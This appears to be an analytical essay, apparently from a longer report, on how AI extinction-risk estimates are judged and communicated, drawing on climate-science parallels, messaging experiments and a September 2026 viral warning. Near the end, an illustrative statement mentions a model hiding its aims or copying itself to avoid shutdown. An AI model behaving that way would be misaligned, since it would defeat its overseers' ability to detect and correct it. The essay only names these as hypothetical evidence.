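Many of the people who estimate the probability of AI catastrophe build the systems, and some own shares in the companies. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), a professor of communication argues that their warnings advertise the product, intentionally or not. OpenAI and Anthropic are considering listing their shares, and a technology that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to justify an enormous price. *Nature* made a similar charge in a 2023 editorial and added that talk of all-powerful AI weakens the case for regulation.

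Coxon denied that the warnings were "a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell AI. That is true, but it also means that we can't judge whether a warning is correct by whether it helps to sell AI. In more than seventy AI commercials, Serazio found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that companies don't use doom to attract customers, though they might still use it to impress investors. The claim about regulation fits some insiders badly, since over a thousand employees of AI companies have asked the US government to help make slowing down possible.

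*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), the philosopher Huw Price's reply to *Nature*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before we take it seriously. Price also argues that people often attack the motives of experts who bring unwelcome news. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

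The Challenger case shows that ignoring insiders can be dangerous and that a stake in a project can lead people to understate its risk. Chen reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers depend on, puts the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. Anyone who discounts Hubinger's 10% because he works for Anthropic should also discount Huang's 0% because he runs Nvidia. Price's principle is a reason to take a warning seriously, but it doesn't make 10% a better estimate than 1%. The shuttle engineers also knew far more about their seals than anyone knows about extinction by AI.

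Insiders do have evidence that others lack, because they see new models months before the public and read internal incident reports. Some have taken financial risks to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take back such shares. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

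A warning that costs the speaker money is much better evidence of sincerity than a free one. Suppose that 30% of insiders who believe in the danger would give a free warning, and so would 20% of those who don't, because it might help sales. Believers would then be only 1.5 times as likely to warn as non-believers. If warning cost a fortune, and the percentages fell to 10% and 0.5%, believers would be 20 times as likely to warn. But sincere people can still be wrong, and their willingness to give up money doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

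Ties to industry can also be indirect. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleges that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. Such ties should be public, but they don't show that anyone altered a finding, and the panel's September brief was unflattering to OpenAI.

Excluding everyone with a financial interest would remove many of the people who know the newest models best. An assessment body should instead use company staff mainly as witnesses who supply evidence and answer questions, while people without a financial interest judge what the evidence implies. If company staff also give probabilities, the body should publish their shareholdings and report the group's median with and without their estimates.

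### How often to report

The IPCC can take several years over a report because the quantities it assesses change slowly. But one study cited by the UN panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, it would grow between threefold and eightfold in a year and at least 380-fold over a five-year reporting cycle, so a report could describe systems no longer in use.

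Slow reporting also worsens what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. According to its page for the *Preliminary Report*, governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but they might get it only after the chance to act has passed. The United Nations describes the panel as "designed to move with the technology". The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027.

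However, a body that works in weeks will probably miss more errors than the IPCC, which overlooked the glacier error despite years of review. The September brief appeared about two months after the incident ended, as an "advance unedited version" that the panel expects to update. Frequent estimates can also change for reasons unrelated to the danger, as the weekly forecasts by AI models may have done.

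An AI body could update different parts of its assessment at different speeds. It could keep its definitions, likelihood terms and main questions fixed for several years, so that successive figures are comparable. It could ask the same groups for new probabilities every year, and publish short briefs on important events within weeks. In each brief, it should say whether the event is a reason to change the latest annual estimate, or that nobody knows yet.

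## Presenting the estimate to the public

Whoever publishes an estimate controls its wording, but not how journalists and politicians interpret it. Climate researchers have argued about how much to emphasise worst cases, and have seen an IPCC finding become a slogan that the IPCC never wrote. AI researchers had a similar experience in September 2026.

### The dispute over worst cases

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had dangerously neglected the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or human extinction. Text-mining studies had found that IPCC reports gave too little coverage to warming of 3°C or more, given its likelihood. Kemp and colleagues blamed the focus on the Paris Agreement's targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, scientists' fear of seeming alarmist, and the difficulty of studying how one disaster sets off another.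 *Climate Endgame* also cites a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% of which had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. None of the IPCC's 14 special reports had covered catastrophic climate change, so Kemp and colleagues asked for one that did.

Luke Kemp and his colleagues hoped that knowing the worst cases would prompt action, as research on nuclear winter had prompted action on disarmament in the 1980s. They gave no probability of catastrophe. In *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say*, Borenstein (2022) reports that Kemp told the Associated Press that extinction within a century was highly unlikely, but that even a 1% chance of global catastrophe would be "way too high".

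Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophic outcomes deserve study but denied that scientists were neglecting them. RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, and its successor made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's two latest volumes on impacts. Under more plausible emissions, they wrote, projected economic damage in 2100 ranges from about 2% to 15% of world output, and most countries would still become much richer. They also warned that fear can lead to terrible policies. Forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In a recent international survey of young people, 45% said that thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives.

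Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting mentions of a high-emissions scenario does not measure research on catastrophe, because moderate warming could also be catastrophic if societies proved fragile or responded badly. They listed five layers in which disaster could occur: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and human reactions. If each layer independently has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one layer is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%.

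The example shows that small risks add up, but it is not evidence that the risk is 5%, because Kemp and colleagues chose the 99% for illustration. With 99.9% per layer, the total would be 0.5%. They also present independence as a cautious assumption, but it gives almost the highest total possible with a 1% risk per layer. If the same events caused disaster in every layer, the total would be only 1%. Dependence increases the total only if trouble in one layer raises the risk in others above 1%, which is plausible for climate but needs separate evidence.

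Kemp and colleagues have the stronger argument about research, because a study can assume extreme emissions and still leave out famine, war and the collapse of governments. But Burgess and colleagues are right that emphasizing the worst case has drawbacks, and researchers can study it without putting it in every headline. Hausfather repeated his warning about confusing the worst case with the likely one, but told the Associated Press that catastrophic scenarios are worth examining. Kim Cobb, another climate scientist, thought that talking about extinction is a poor way to communicate because people dismiss it as "doomsday mongering".

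### How 2030 became "12 years left"

The slogan "12 years left" grew out of two findings in the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, published in October 2018. The report forecasts that warming is likely to pass 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continues at the current rate. It also finds that in modelled pathways that keep warming at or close to 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

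Neither finding implies a catastrophe in 2030. But the Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN", and Live Science's *Are We Really Running Out of Time to Stop Climate Change?* lists similar ones from Vox and Smithsonian. In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that "the world is going to end in 12 years" unless we address climate change. Within three months, people were presenting the early end of a range as a fixed date and a condition for meeting a target as a condition for survival.

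Myles Allen, a lead author of the report, objected to both common readings of the slogan in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019). He explained that the best estimate for reaching 1.5°C was around 2040, and that the world would not fall apart then. He also said that people did not have 12 years in which to act, because emissions had to start falling at once, and even halving them by 2030 gave only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. Several climate scientists made similar points in Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019), where Kate Marvel of NASA compared climate change to a slope rather than a cliff. The news site ThinkProgress defended Ocasio-Cortez for making "the exact same point as the IPCC", but while she was right about the urgency, the IPCC had not predicted the end of the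 world.

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues credited the headlines with setting off school strikes, the Green New Deal proposal and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. The headlines probably helped, but they cannot be the only cause, because Greta Thunberg had begun her school strike nearly two months before the IPCC report came out. Asayama and colleagues worried that politicians would look for ways to extend the deadline, for example by cooling the planet artificially while emissions continued. They also feared that people would stop trusting climate scientists if 2030 came without a disaster. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the slogan openly instead of staying silent to protect its neutrality.

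The IPCC confused readers with another date in a 2022 report, which said that emissions would peak "at the latest before 2025" in pathways that limit warming. According to The ASEAN Post's *Climate Change*, many people concluded that emissions could safely rise for three more years. Scientists who had worked on the report said that emissions needed to fall immediately.

An AI forecast can go wrong in the same way. Extinction, unlike most climate damage, would have a sharp threshold, but nobody knows where it is. If humanity survives until 2036, many people will say that a forecast of a 10% risk of extinction by then was a false alarm, although it gave survival a 90% chance. Suppose someone considers a 10% risk and a 1% risk equally credible today. Surviving the decade should lower their confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 48%. Forecasters should explain this when they publish,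 because the explanation will sound like an excuse if they wait until afterwards.

### Whether deadlines and fear lead to action

Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested the "12 years" message on more than 1,000 people, according to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. One group read a news article that gave the deadline, another read one that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing. People who read the deadline article saw climate change as a more severe threat than the control group did and supported political action more strongly. They also felt more able to do something about climate change, which counts against the fear that deadlines make people give up.

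The refutation also made people feel more able to act, but did not significantly increase support for political action compared with the control group. Showing that the deadline worked better than its refutation would require comparing the two articles directly. Because the control group read no article, it is also hard to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of reading about climate change at all. An experiment in 2021 could not test how people will react if 2030 passes without an obvious catastrophe.

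The way a message expresses time can matter too. King's Business School's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports that "within 20 years" makes an environmental threat feel closer than the equivalent "by 2046" does. In one test, wording that gave the time left had a 25% higher engagement rate, according to London Business School. But such wording goes out of date, because someone who reads "within the next decade" in 2029 may count ten years from then.

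A message that makes people more willing to share climate information may not make them put more effort into climate action. An experiment published in 2024 by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach. Participants could also have real trees planted by searching pages of numbers for those that met a rule, a deliberately tedious task. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees planted, and several, including the doom message, reduced it.

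The experiment is a good reason not to judge a warning by how widely people share it. It does not support the broader conclusion of *The Messaging of Climate Change*, a blog post, that people resist any message that asks them to make an effort. Several quite different approaches reduced tree planting, so gloom may not have been the cause, and searching through numbers is very unlike voting or joining a campaign.

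Very few experiments have tested messages about AI extinction. The most useful are three that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. People saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is evidence against a common complaint, which Shendruk repeats, that talk of extinction makes people worry less about the harm AI does now. The experiments do not show how the headlines affect the time politicians spend on each problem.

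Hoes and Gilardi did not test a stated probability, and nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on how a figure such as 10% affects trust or action. Most available advice comes from campaigners' experience. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has worked on climate for years, claims that constant doom produced denial and helplessness, and suggests that AI campaigners talk about everyday concerns. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people named job loss as a worry and 27% rogue AI. Kohl and Stenhouse found no such helplessness, at least after a single article. Talking about jobs may well reach more people, but it doesn't inform them about the risk of extinction.

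### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020. Participants read facts about subjects such as global warming and immigration, and one experiment used an article on the BBC News website. Some people saw only a figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a range.

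Giving the public a range can increase trust in scientists. In a 2019 study, Lauren Howe and colleagues gave a representative sample of 1,174 Americans predictions of sea level rise. Some predictions had only a central estimate, some added the worst case, and some added both the best and the worst case. Giving both raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by about 8 percentage points compared with the central estimate alone. Adding only the worst case did not raise trust. The benefit of giving both disappeared when the text said that storm surges made the full effects impossible to predict.

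Anyone who gives an honest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI has to admit that the range itself might be wrong, and that kind of admission cancelled the benefit in Howe's study. The admission is still worth making, because without it people would trust the estimate more than the evidence justifies. Both studies also concerned figures based on data or physical models. A personal judgement about an unprecedented event might lose more trust when the person making it admits how little evidence supports it, and that greater loss would probably be justified.

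### The September 2026 episode

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability.

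Hubinger supplied one about 80 minutes later, judging by the times encoded in the two posts' ID numbers. He wrote that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making it reliably act as people intend.

Axios reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views within days, though one person can view a post many times. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball recounts the exchange in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Harford quotes a further remark by Hinton to the BBC, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", which was at least as important as the first but is much less memorable.

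Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had introduced with a Republican that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Sanders had also invited senators to hear from Hinton and two others who have warned about AI, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra.

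A senior Democrat on one committee was less impressed, telling Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. President Trump said he had no concerns about it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). The warning got politicians' attention very quickly, but that attention may not lead to legislation.

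Some journalists challenged the number itself. Shendruk called it "a hunch with a percent sign", but also misreported it. After quoting Hubinger's "within the next decade", she described the figure as the chance that AI would destroy humanity "by 2030". She may have combined his probability with Coxon's date. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 implies about a 22% chance over the full decade, more than double Hubinger's minimum.

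Ball, a science writer, thought critics should challenge the framing rather than the numbers, because the AI industry had persuaded people that only its own experts could judge the danger. Journalists should ask where such claims come from, but a government still needs some idea of the probability.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. He repeats the argument that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. This is a reason to study the problem even for readers who do not believe Hubinger's figure, provided the research would reduce the probability by that much.

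### A judgement heard as a safety finding

Axios suggested that people inside and outside AI companies understand a 10% chance of catastrophe differently. Among researchers, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but to everyone else it sounds as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

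People who hear the number this way misunderstand its source. Aviation engineers have to show that any failure that could destroy an airliner has a chance of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. They can base this on tests of parts, records of past failures and knowledge of how the aircraft works. Hubinger has seen evidence about AI models that the public has not, but he has no comparable method for turning it into a probability of extinction.

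It is reasonable for people to be alarmed by a researcher's 10% estimate of AI catastrophe, because a sincere 10% implies the same expected loss as a calculated one. A researcher who says 10% but means "I have no idea" should say that instead. How far other people should adopt the number depends partly on whether it is a judgement or an engineering result.

### Rewriting the estimate

Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, asks forecasters to define the event, state their assumptions and explain which observations would change their minds. He also wants journalists to say early what kind of evidence supports an alarming claim. Hubinger's sentence gives a probability and a time period, and the word "personally" hints at the basis for the estimate. A fuller version might read as follows.

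> [This statement is an illustration, not Hubinger's words.] In my personal judgement, there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill every human being within ten years, by September 2036. I assume that companies will keep improving AI at about the present pace and that governments will impose no major new limits. I base the estimate on my work with current models and on arguments about future ones, not on a tested method or past cases. Experts disagree widely. In a 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, while a few researchers think extinction is almost certain. I would lower my estimate if we could reliably detect a model that was hiding its aims, and raise it if a model managed to copy itself and avoid shutdown outside a test.

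The assumptions, the account of the evidence and the last sentence are invented and do not appear in the post. Only Hubinger could supply the real ones, and supplying them might change his estimate. Suppose his overall estimate is 10%, and he thinks there is an even chance that governments will impose limits that halve the risk. His estimate without such limits would be about 13%, so adding the assumption that there are no limits while keeping the 10% would misstate his view.

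The illustration replaces a ten-word sentence with nearly 140 words, and would not fit in a standard post on X. Most people would see only the first sentence, so it includes the event, the date and the fact that the estimate is a personal judgement. It keeps "within ten years" for urgency and adds the date to make clear which ten years are meant.

The longer version also loses force. It sounds carefully vetted, while Hubinger's post sounds spontaneous and alarmed. Anyone who wants to ignore the warning can quote the lower figure of 2%, and can cite the admission that no tested method supports the estimate as a reason for doing so. Far fewer people would probably have shared the longer version.
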